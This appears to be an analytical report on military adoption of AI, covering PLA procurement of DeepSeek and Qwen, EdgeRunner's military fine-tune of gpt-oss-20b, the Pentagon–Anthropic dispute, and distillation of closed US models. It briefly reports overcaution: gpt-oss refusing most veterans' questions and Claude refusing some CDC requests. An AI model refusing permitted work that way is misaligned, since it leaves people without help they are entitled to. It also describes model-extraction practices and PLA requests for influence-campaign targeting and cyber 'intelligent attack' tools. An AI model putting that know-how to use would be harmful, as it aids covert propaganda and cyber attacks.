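| Reuters in the Taipei Times, October 2025 | Hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records | A dozen notices from 2025 involved DeepSeek and one mentioned Qwen |
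| Probasco and colleagues, February 2026 | More than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024 | Some asked for DeepSeek models |
| McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026 | Thousands of AI-related notices from about three years | Buyers wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and others |
| House Select Committee on China and Homeland Security Committee, November 2026 | Military purchasing records going back to at least October 2024 | Buyers named DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM, Kimi and MiniMax |

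The largest number in the table, the 9,000 notices collected by Probasco and colleagues, is easy to misread because only some of the notices concern language models. Probasco and colleagues selected them with keywords and an OpenAI model, and counted anything that might support AI, including drones, virtual-reality equipment and data storage. The collection ends in December 2024, before R1 came out, so it misses the later surge in requests for DeepSeek. Probasco and colleagues still report requests for DeepSeek, which is odd because Haver found none before February 2025. Either Haver missed some early ones, or Probasco and colleagues took that finding from notices they collected later.

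The reviews also overlap. Haver describes a request for a language-model system to detect "early signs and related signals" of infectious disease, as do Probasco and colleagues, and this is almost certainly the same notice. Reuters saw Jamestown's report before publication but could not verify all the notices behind it. The six reviews agree that DeepSeek was the PLA's favourite in 2025, but their overlap means they are not six independent confirmations.

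Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Probasco and colleagues omitted citations to individual notices because the documents are sensitive and no longer online.

### What the PLA asked for

In August 2025 a PLA unit sought a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. DeepSeek could do the first four tasks with almost no modification. The last two are harder because DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models handle only text. A supplier would have to connect them to separate programs that process coordinates and images, and DeepSeek might do little more than pass on the user's question and explain the result. A procurement notice that names a model is therefore weak evidence of how much of the work the model would do.

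McFaul and Bresnick also report a request for a DeepSeek-based command system for a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, and the same caution applies to it. They think such a system could help coordinate drone swarms. A language model is too slow to steer drones, so it would more likely turn a commander's order into tasks for other software, much as Llama set the strategy in AVIC's jamming study.

Language models are better suited to propaganda, since they write persuasive text well in many styles and languages without much adaptation. Another buyer wanted DeepSeek for systems used in "psychological attack". Probasco and colleagues found a related request for a language model to gather information from the internet and analyse the people an influence campaign would target.

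The notices in the House report suggest that buyers later became more open to models other than DeepSeek. In January 2026, according to IANS, a PLA buyer wanted servers for an "intelligent command information system" on which developers could use Qwen as well as DeepSeek. In May, apparently of the same year, the military invited comments on a project involving DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax. All four model families had to work on an internal military network with no internet access, where staff would use them to write software and build agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. In a notice dated 2 July, a buyer sought either DeepSeek or Qwen to help write and check medical records and support clinical decisions.

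A buyer that lists several models can replace one when a better one appears or when its developer changes the terms. There are only a few notices, and the committees chose them, but the notices are consistent with how commercial users treat open-weight models.

### One cyber range or two

The most aggressive request concerns a cyber range, a closed network on which people practise attacking and defending computers. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from a military unit in Anhui province for a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". The system had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

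The House report also describes a notice for a cyber range. IANS dates that notice to 10 July, without giving the year, and quotes the same two phrases. The two notices have different dates, so they are separate, but they may be for the same project.

The unit in Anhui may have advertised its project twice, perhaps first to announce its plans and later to invite bids. CSET counts both kinds of document as requests. Alternatively, a second unit may have copied the wording. Probasco and colleagues found strikingly similar requirements in notices for base security systems, so shared phrases are weak evidence that two notices describe the same project. If the July notice dates from 2026, it came 16 months after the first. That would be a long gap for a PLA buyer, since many projects in CSET's collection had to be finished within three to six months.

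Whether there were one or two confirmed projects remains unresolved, so it is safer to count one. In either case, the buyer wanted a place to train. The committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

### Sixteen H100s and a model that may be Llama

In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States had barred from export to China since 2022. According to McFaul and Bresnick, the laboratory wanted to use "DeepSeek-70B" and Alibaba's "Qwen-32B" in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling, presumably of how objects appear on radar and heat sensors.

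DeepSeek's own large models, V3 and R1, each have 671 billion parameters. Its only model with 70 billion is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it published alongside R1 and made by distillation, fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on examples produced with R1. It did the same with smaller Llama and Qwen models. The two largest distilled models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, the sizes the laboratory requested.

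The laboratory therefore probably meant a model descended from Llama, though this is an inference because CSET gives only the short names. DeepSeek also released its own 67-billion-parameter model in 2023, and someone could have rounded that up to 70. But that model was badly outdated by May 2025, and a laboratory seeking 16 of the best chips it could name is unlikely to have wanted it.

If the inference is right, part of the PLA's move to Chinese models involved a modified version of Llama. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, a month after the ChatBIT story, and by January 2025 DeepSeek had trained it to reason better. Meta's licence, including its ban on military use, still applies to the modified model, so the laboratory would have broken the same rule as ChatBIT's makers. The counts of notices naming DeepSeek may include other such cases, since buyers often don't specify which DeepSeek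 model they want.

The laboratory may have wanted sixteen H100s so that it could retrain the whole model. An H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two could hold a 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Full fine-tuning would need about 840 gigabytes, at the 12 bytes per weight that Dettmers and colleagues reported, and sixteen H100s have 1,280. The laboratory could also have wanted the chips to serve many users or run several experiments at once.

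Other buyers also asked for American chips. In a July 2025 notice, one sought a server with Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, to simulate a "demonstration and verification system". A year earlier, a PLA unit wanted to rent 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, equivalent to 10,000 processor cores running for six weeks, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but could not estimate how much of it the PLA obtained.

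Patents are slightly better evidence of use, because they often describe equipment the inventors worked with. Reuters found that the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the "Seven Sons" universities had filed 35 patent applications over two years that mentioned Nvidia's A100, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters could not tell whether the Nvidia chips had reached China before the export ban. Nvidia said that small quantities of old, second-hand products enable nothing new, and that China has enough domestic chips for its military.

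Many notices require domestic technology, and Jamestown analyst Sunny Cheung told Reuters that the PLA was turning to contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware. Such claims need checking, because Costello, a former White House cyber official now at the data company WireScreen, reports that procurement records frequently concealed the presence of American chips in "domestic" Chinese servers.

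### Doubts among PLA researchers

In a paper cited by the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology claim that DeepSeek's design cut the energy used in training by about 40% compared with models of GPT-4's class. They treat such savings as essential for running the model near the front. But the 40% figure covers training, which DeepSeek has already done. A unit that downloads the finished model needs to know how much power it takes to run.

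Researchers at Xi'an Technological University reported that their DeepSeek system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. Reuters could not verify this. The human figure works out to about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too short to plan anything, so it seems to be an estimate for a task that no staff would do by hand.

Other PLA authors are more cautious. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy warned that DeepSeek sometimes gives unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defense institutes also found that its response time fluctuated and that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. Commanders may find unpredictable delays harder to plan around than consistently slow responses.

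They also complained that tests had been too small to support firm conclusions. For example, if a model makes a dangerous target assignment once in every 50 attempts on average, the chance that a test of 20 attempts will miss the problem is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%.

One of the reported criticisms is confused. In Jamestown's account, the Army academy's researchers considered R1 too large for small unmanned vehicles and recommended the "more compact" V3, despite its weaker reasoning. The two models are the same size, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further. Even at 4 bits per weight, either would take up more than 300 gigabytes, far too much for a vehicle that small. The researchers may have meant that R1 is slower, since it writes out its reasoning before answering, or they may have been thinking of the smaller distilled models.

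Some analysts also worry about openness, because an adversary can download the same weights as the PLA and use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. Supporters of wider use propose watermarks, stricter login checks and joint verification. These measures would help protect a PLA system from intruders, but they cannot stop an adversary from studying a downloaded copy.

### Police use

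Chinese police have taken up DeepSeek for much the same tasks they had considered for Llama. According to the Jamestown Foundation, forces are testing it for combining case data, writing incident reports and advising officers on the street. Police journals also propose using it to predict trouble from traffic, online behaviour and population data.

Jamestown also describes police embedding DeepSeek in video surveillance to analyse faces, vehicles and crowds. A text model could write a report on the footage, but another program would have to recognise the faces. Most of these projects are still pilots, and Jamestown thinks police mainly use DeepSeek to draft documents. That is plausible, but its source is a 2024 book, published before DeepSeek's models became widely used.

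### What the notices can show

A procurement notice is good evidence of demand, because someone in the PLA took the trouble to specify a product and seek bids, and had less reason to exaggerate than a company advertising one. But Probasco and colleagues state explicitly that a notice does not establish that a supplier delivered the system, that it worked, or that soldiers used it. They also read the small budgets and short deadlines as signs that many projects were experiments.

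The scale of these purchases is hard to judge. According to Jamestown, the PLA's procurement platform publishes around 25,000 notices a day. At that rate it would publish about 4.5 million in six months, and even a hundred DeepSeek notices would be one in 45,000. Comparing DeepSeek with other models is more useful than measuring its share of all notices, since armies also buy food, fuel and building work. DeepSeek was well ahead of the other models in 2025.

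Counting notices can also understate use, because the platform omits classified purchases and a unit with its own servers and engineers can install a free model without buying anything. The number of working systems could therefore be higher or lower than the number of notices.

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 award notices, which name the winning bidder, for AI-related work in 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, of which only 338 won more than once. State-owned companies and research institutes with long ties to the PLA were still the leading winners, whereas Jamestown found that private companies had won most of the DeepSeek contracts. Smaller firms may have been quicker to offer a new model that anyone could download.

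A contract does not guarantee a working product. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that sells servers based on Huawei chips and has clearance for classified projects. *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (Sun, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the PLA banned the company from military procurement for a year for submitting false documents in a bid. Sun does not connect the false documents to a DeepSeek project, but argues that the case shows why the number of contracts is a poor measure of capability. Sun also writes that Jamestown examined hundreds of DeepSeek notices, but Jamestown reported dozens, from a larger set of several hundred.

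Most evidence of delivery comes from sellers. The software company TRS said in its annual report for 2024 that it had rebuilt its intelligence model on DeepSeek and that the model's customers included "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities. Haver thought this meant the PLA was probably using DeepSeek for intelligence, but warned that suppliers have an incentive to exaggerate.

NORINCO unveiled a vehicle called the P60 in February 2025. Reuters described it as powered by DeepSeek and able to carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. DeepSeek's R1 model had been public for only a few weeks by then, so DeepSeek is unlikely to have been central to how the vehicle drives. NORINCO may have added it late, perhaps to interpret orders.

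### The visits to Zhipu

None of these notices shows that a model's developer worked with the PLA. A US State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, but a contractor can install DeepSeek's models without the company's help or knowledge. The House committees offered a different kind of evidence about Zhipu, which develops GLM and is already under American export restrictions.

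The committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. According to IANS, the committees identified the unit as the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, whose work is thought to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. From this they inferred, with "moderate confidence", that Zhipu and the unit had a channel to each other.

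American intelligence agencies use that phrase for a judgment based on information that is credible and plausible but lacks the quality or corroboration needed for high confidence. The committees seem to use it the same way. It applies to their interpretation of the visits, since they report the visits themselves as fact. They did not say what the visitors discussed.

The unit could download the published versions of GLM without visiting Zhipu. If the visits were about models, the unit may have wanted help adapting them or access to versions that Zhipu had not released. Either would be closer cooperation than any procurement notice shows. But the visits could also have been about an ordinary purchase or a security problem. The House Homeland Security Committee lists a classified annex in the report's table of contents, so the committees may have stronger evidence than they have made public.

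## American military models that run offline

Before August 2025, the obvious American model for an isolated military network was Llama, which military users could adopt only with Meta's permission. That month OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their licence, Apache 2.0, does not restrict military use, so a contractor could install them on an air-gapped network without asking OpenAI. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) reports significant interest from the armed forces and their contractors, who wanted secure systems they could customise and run offline.

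Lilt, a Californian translation company, has customers of this kind. Lilt (2022) was already advertising software that worked in air-gapped environments three years before gpt-oss came out, so such work was possible before OpenAI's release widened the choice of models. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO invests in AI-enabled translation for military-wide use*, the Pentagon's AI office later gave Lilt a contract to add military vocabulary to its platform. The uses range from translating foreign technical manuals to supporting "direct action missions", the military term for raids and similar operations. One Army school used to take a year to translate the material for its 11-month Spanish-language staff course. In 2025 it did so in a few weeks with Lilt's software. These figures come from a press release and measure only speed, so they don't show how accurate the translations were.

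The gpt-oss models lagged behind rivals in ways that matter to such users. They handle only text, so a company like Lilt, whose platform also translates audio and video, would need a separate program for speech. They also refuse many requests. In EdgeRunner AI's refusal tests, the larger model answered almost none of the veterans' questions. By then EdgeRunner had retrained the smaller model for military work.

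### How EdgeRunner 20B was made and tested

In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) describe fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b for military work on 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs. They made the pairs from military documents and websites, using language models at every stage. One model summarised each document. A second used the summary as context to write questions and answers about each chunk of the document. A third accepted, corrected or discarded each pair.

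The team then trained all of the model's weights, rather than a LoRA adapter, in ten passes through the data, and compressed most of them back to four bits each. Finding good settings took more than 40 runs. The results were especially sensitive to the learning rate, which determines how far each correction moves the weights. In two otherwise identical runs, the model made more than four times as many errors on infantry questions when the rate was ten times higher. Adding worked reasoning written by gpt-oss-120b also made the results worse. The researchers suspect this was because they were trying to add knowledge, for which the simplest examples worked best.

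They wrote four military test sets and compared their model with GPT-5, which was OpenAI's leading closed model at the time. Both models can reason at length before answering, and the user sets the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. A fine-tuned Llama model graded each answer against a reference answer. The last three columns of the table show which model did significantly better at each level of effort.

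| Test set | Questions | How the questions were written | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | With AI help, then checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | EdgeRunner |
| Combat medic | 446 | With AI help, then checked by Army officers | Tie | Tie | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | From scratch by a former Army cyber expert | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | With AI help, then checked by Army officers | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner | EdgeRunner |

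EdgeRunner 20B had three wins, seven ties and two losses against GPT-5. It lost narrowly on general knowledge, with about 5% more errors, and heavily on medicine, with about 69% more. EdgeRunner's medical answers also got worse when its reasoning effort was set higher, while GPT-5's improved.

To check whether the model had lost general ability, the team also compared it with the original gpt-oss-20b on six public tests of science, mathematics, following instructions, broad knowledge and resistance to common misconceptions. Only one of the 18 comparisons showed a significant loss, on school mathematics at low effort, where errors rose by about 29%. This loss may be due to chance, since 18 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm.

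### What "parity" means here

The researchers write in their abstract that EdgeRunner 20B matches or exceeds GPT-5 "with 95%+ statistical significance" in every case but two. That level of significance applies to the three wins but not to the seven ties. A tie means only that the test found no significant difference between the models, which is likely when there are few questions. At medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5 on cyber operations and 32% more on combat medicine, but both results count as ties.

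Nor do readers know how good either model was, because the researchers published errors only relative to GPT-5's. Their margins of error allow a rough estimate. If a grader marks n answers right or wrong and a share e are wrong, the standard error of e, as a fraction of e, is

√((1 − e) / (n × e))

The researchers give a margin of 1.73% for GPT-5 on the 5,000 general questions, which implies an error rate of about 40%. The rate could be higher, depending on how they calculated the margin. If the estimate is right, parity on this test means that both models got at least two in five questions wrong.

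EdgeRunner AI built both the model and the tests, and for three of the four test sets it generated candidate questions with an adapted version of the pipeline that had produced the training data. The team removed questions that closely matched training examples, but two differently worded questions can still cover the same paragraph of the same manual. EdgeRunner 20B had probably been trained on many of the publications behind the tests, while GPT-5 had only its general training. All three of EdgeRunner 20B's wins came on the sets made with that pipeline. On the cyber questions, the only ones a person wrote without AI, EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5 at two of the three settings.

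The main results also leave out the unmodified gpt-oss-20b, so they don't show how much the 1.6 million examples helped. The base model may already have been close to GPT-5 on some of these questions.

EdgeRunner keeps the test sets secret for national security reasons, though it invites American service members and civil servants to request an audit. Even a favourable audit would show only that the model can answer questions about doctrine. In the field, a medic may describe symptoms badly or omit an important fact, and a planner may have contradictory reports. The study tested neither situation, and no soldiers used the model to do a job as part of it.

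Still, a model small enough for a laptop did about as well as a much larger closed model on many factual questions about military procedure. With document search, which EdgeRunner's product includes, such a model may be enough for someone who needs to look up a maintenance step offline.

### What it costs to run on a laptop

At four bits per weight, 20 billion parameters take up about 10 gigabytes, and EdgeRunner's somewhat larger file fits on a good laptop. FitzGerald and colleagues timed the base model, which is the same size. It generated 262 tokens a second on a desktop with an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming GPU, compared with the 155 they cite for GPT-5 over the internet. It generated 95 on a high-end MacBook Pro and 23 on a MacBook Air, which is still faster than most people read.

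They also estimated what the cloud model would cost one user for a year. Asking 25 ordinary questions each working day would cost $249. The same number of longer tasks, in which the model searches and writes code by itself, would cost $6,273, and a program that checked a stream of data every minute would cost $14,454. A local model has no such fees once the user owns the computer, but the comparison leaves out electricity, technical support and the price of EdgeRunner's own software.

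Cheap computers also can't do all of this work. The monitoring program runs every 60 seconds, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 1,500 each time. At the speeds the team measured, each run would take about 93 seconds on the MacBook Air and about 22 seconds on the MacBook Pro. The MacBook Pro could therefore keep up, but not for long on its battery.

### Palantir and Nemotron

Larger agencies can run open-weight models on their own servers. In June 2026, Palantir launched a system for adapting Nvidia's open Nemotron models and installing them on classified and other sensitive networks. According to *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies* (Edwards, 2026), the system records how staff use a model and trains the model further on those records, while keeping each customer's data separate.

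This would turn fine-tuning from a single project, such as EdgeRunner's, into routine maintenance. An agency could teach a model the vocabulary of a new mission without sending anything to Nvidia. But the records would include the staff's mistakes, and someone would have to keep the model from learning them. The announcement describes what agencies can do with the system, which is weaker evidence than a report of an agency using it. Nvidia can afford to give Nemotron away because it sells the chips customers need to run it.

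### GenAI.mil and the closed models

Most Pentagon staff who use a language model at work use a closed one. The department's main service, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users by June. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the arrival of those two closed models on 31 August. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the weekly figure in September. Daily and weekly figures are not directly comparable, so it is unclear how much use grew over the summer. Two million people would be about two thirds of the department's workforce, far more than any open-weight military model is known to have reached.

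GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reports that its version of ChatGPT keeps users' data inside the Pentagon's environment and that OpenAI does not train on it. These protections remove one reason to prefer a local model, but a unit that has lost its connection still cannot use the service.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they get done. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a paid Claude account at home could equal four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other programs. The official also said that users could not build agents with it, although a Navy photograph from July shows sailors being trained to do so. Access may have varied between units.

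Large closed models are usually stronger than anything that fits on a laptop, and even EdgeRunner's researchers expect a small model to be inferior overall. The Pentagon can use a closed model without training or maintaining it, but it has to agree on terms with the developer.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In late 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to add Claude to GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon then demanded permission "for all lawful uses", and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in mass surveillance.

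On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use emergency powers to compel it. The supply-chain label is meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing business with the company.

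Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence that it could. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or a contractor, and after that it cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The military version includes a program that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the program cannot block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical means of enforcing the two restrictions.

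Anthropic had other forms of leverage. It could sue over a breach of contract if it discovered one. It chose what went into the model during training, including what the model would refuse. It could also decline to supply the next version, which matters when models improve every few months. In an April order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the appeals court in Washington noted that the Pentagon relied on Anthropic for regular updates.

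Refusals can unintentionally inconvenience customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. An agency using an open-weight model could have retrained it if the agency had engineers who knew how.

The Pentagon's argument about delay was stronger. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders expected officials to call the company in real time to request an exception to either restriction. If so, a commander might have had to wait for the company's answer during an attack. In a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer objected to suppliers "reserving a private veto over lawful operations", but "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. The company could not block a use, and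 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The department was slow to switch, however. In early March it gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of classified work had moved off them. He also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake.

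### Where the court cases stand

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. Judge Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first law was arbitrary. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

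The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which asked the parties to explain whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. At the hearing in May, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the company could be reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September the same two judges upheld the designation under the second law, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

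On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the September ruling stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, argued on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How much control a developer keeps

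OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI can end it if the Pentagon breaks its terms. Because OpenAI also runs the models, it has more power in theory to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this, so a supplier's control over the technology cannot have been its only objection to Anthropic.

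| | OpenAI's cloud agreement | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | OpenAI | The Pentagon or its contractors | Anyone who downloads it |
| Can the developer detect a forbidden use? | Yes, according to OpenAI | No | No |
| Can it stop a model already in use? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it refuse one customer the next version? | Yes | Yes | Only by not publishing it |

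In January 2026 Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". An open-weight model under Apache 2.0 fits that description better than any closed model. If OpenAI objected to how the Pentagon used gpt-oss, it could complain publicly or stop releasing new versions, but the copies on military computers would keep working. Those copies would, however, fall further behind the closed models each year.

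OpenAI's positions on where its models may run are hard to reconcile. It does not let the Pentagon install its closed models on edge devices (computers in the field) because someone might then use the models in autonomous lethal weapons. Yet six months before its agreement with the Pentagon, it had published gpt-oss-20b, which runs on a laptop. The risk is lower with gpt-oss-20b because it is much less capable and a text model alone can't steer a weapon, but OpenAI cannot check how anyone uses it.

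The PLA can download the same OpenAI model that EdgeRunner used, without OpenAI's approval. EdgeRunner kept its test questions secret but published the training settings it had found after more than 40 runs. A Chinese military laboratory could start from those settings and use a similar pipeline to train a model on its own doctrine. It would probably choose a Qwen model instead of OpenAI's, because Qwen models handle Chinese better and refuse fewer requests.

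## Chinese defense models trained on the outputs of closed American models

OpenAI and Anthropic have never published the weights of GPT-3.5 or Claude, so the PLA cannot download and retrain these models as the ChatBIT team did with Llama. But anyone who can query a closed model can save its answers and train another model on them. Baptista (2026) found that Chinese military researchers had done this with models from both companies (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Reuters, 31 July).

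### How one model learns from another

The technique is called distillation. Developers put many questions to a strong model, the teacher, and save its answers. They then fine-tune a smaller model, the student, to give the same answers. After that, they can run the student on their own computers without further access to the teacher.

In the version that Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced in 2015, the developers run both models and can use the teacher's probabilities as well as its final answer. Suppose an image model gives a picture a 70% chance of showing a destroyer, 25% a frigate and 5% a fishing boat. The training program then adjusts the student to lower

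−(0.70 log s₁ + 0.25 log s₂ + 0.05 log s₃)

where s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the student's own probabilities for the three ships. The total is lowest when they equal the teacher's. The student learns in passing that a destroyer looks more like a frigate than a fishing boat, which the bare label "destroyer" would not have taught it.

Customers of a closed chatbot usually see only its text, so those who train a model on it use ordinary fine-tuning, with the chatbot's answers in place of answers that people wrote. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's view that "synthetic data" is a better name for this practice.

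### Ordinary distillation and unauthorised extraction

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Vicuna, the American chatbot that ChatBIT beat, was fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. The dispute is about whether the original model's developer permits it. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and its policies require approval for national security work. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

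Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, uses the term "adversarial distillation" for large-scale copying that violates such terms. Cheung suggests looking at which capabilities are copied, who copies them and whether they try to hide the student model's origin. These signs all concern conduct because the training itself is the same whether or not the distillation is adversarial.

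Breaking a provider's terms is a separate matter from doing military work. A PLA laboratory that compresses its own image model breaks nobody's terms, and a company could break OpenAI's terms to build a shopping assistant. It is also not always clear which rules applied, because the OpenAI policies that Cheung cites date from October 2025 and January 2026, after journals had published some of the papers.

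### What the review counted

Cheung analysed more than 60 papers for the Jamestown Foundation, which shared the research with Reuters. Reuters checked the papers and added about two dozen military-linked cases, for a total of more than 80 papers and patents. The review showed that PLA-linked researchers widely use distillation, according to the full report as carried by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline.

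That finding covers distillation from any teacher model, including Chinese models and the researchers' own. *媒体：中国军方利用美国AI模型训练国防系统* (2026) ("Media: Chinese military uses American AI models to train defense systems"), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, missed this distinction and reported that Chinese military researchers were making wide use of the outputs of American models.

Neither article lists all the papers. Baptista describes five, two of which used a named American model. Cheung's notes cite about 15 Chinese papers, four of which, according to Cheung, trained a student model on the outputs of a named closed American model, GPT-3.5 in three cases and Claude in one. Only one of the four came from a PLA unit. The review is good evidence that military-linked researchers have used closed American models in this way, but it doesn't show how common this is.

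### Unit 96941's code model

The PLA unit's paper, *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is about generating one-sentence descriptions of code, which help programmers understand software without reading all of it. ChatGPT writes these descriptions well, but programmers have to send it the code. You and colleagues, who all belonged to Unit 96941 in Beijing, wrote that many organisations find this unacceptable. They instead used GPT-3.5's outputs to train an open-source model with 350 million parameters, and reported that it was comparable to GPT-3.5 at this task.

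According to Baptista, the unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information and wanted one that would run entirely on military networks. Baptista also writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process "sensitive military source code", which would have exposed the code to an outside model. More probably, the unit used GPT-3.5 to describe harmless code and intended only the student model to read the secret code. The paper's abstract mentions neither military nor classified code.

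The abstract also follows, almost sentence by sentence, the abstract of *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization* (Su and McMillan, 2023), an American paper from the University of Notre Dame. The two papers use the same teacher model and the same size of student model. They also share a result, which Cheung quotes from the unit's paper, that the two models' summaries did not differ significantly in accuracy, completeness or concision. The resemblance does not show how much of the experiment the unit ran itself, or whether it credited the Americans, since abstracts seldom cite earlier work.

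Su and McMillan explain the method in detail:

1. They took 2.15 million methods, which are short blocks of code, from open-source Java programs.
2. In June 2023 they sent each one to GPT-3.5 and asked for a one-sentence description. They discarded about 20,000 replies that were empty or not in English.
3. They paired the code with the descriptions and fine-tuned jam, a small model already pretrained on 52 million Java methods. This took 10.5 hours on one GPU.
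4. They ran the finished student on new code. It needs only a single GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory, so an organisation can keep it on its own premises.

Fifteen programmers then compared the student's descriptions of 450 methods with GPT-3.5's, and preferred GPT-3.5's in 52% of cases and the student's in 46%. In a separate test, programmers had preferred GPT-3.5's descriptions to those written by the software's own developers 80% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was a better source of examples than the developers.

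The student did this well because the task is narrow. It has about 1/37 the parameters of ChatBIT's base model and would be useless as a general assistant. Su and McMillan cite earlier warnings that small models trained to copy everything ChatGPT does tend to fail on unfamiliar requests. A student trained on open-source Java might also do worse on weapons software, much of which is written in other languages.

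Because Su and McMillan published GPT-3.5's descriptions as a dataset, Unit 96941 could have trained its model without an OpenAI account, and OpenAI could not have stopped it by blocking users in China. The base model may also have been American. Baptista calls it "domestic", but the abstract says only that it was open source, and jam's largest version has exactly 350 million parameters.

The unit's role is also uncertain. Baptista describes it as a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung writes that it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because all unit numbers beginning with 96 belong to that service. Both could be right, since a missile force needs intelligence and cyber staff.

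### Copying a model's reasoning

Cheung told Reuters that Chinese military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models for use in surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. Reasoning is expensive to develop, and a model trained on those steps could handle problems its developers had not foreseen. Unit 96941's one-sentence descriptions contain no reasoning, so its paper does not support Cheung's claim.

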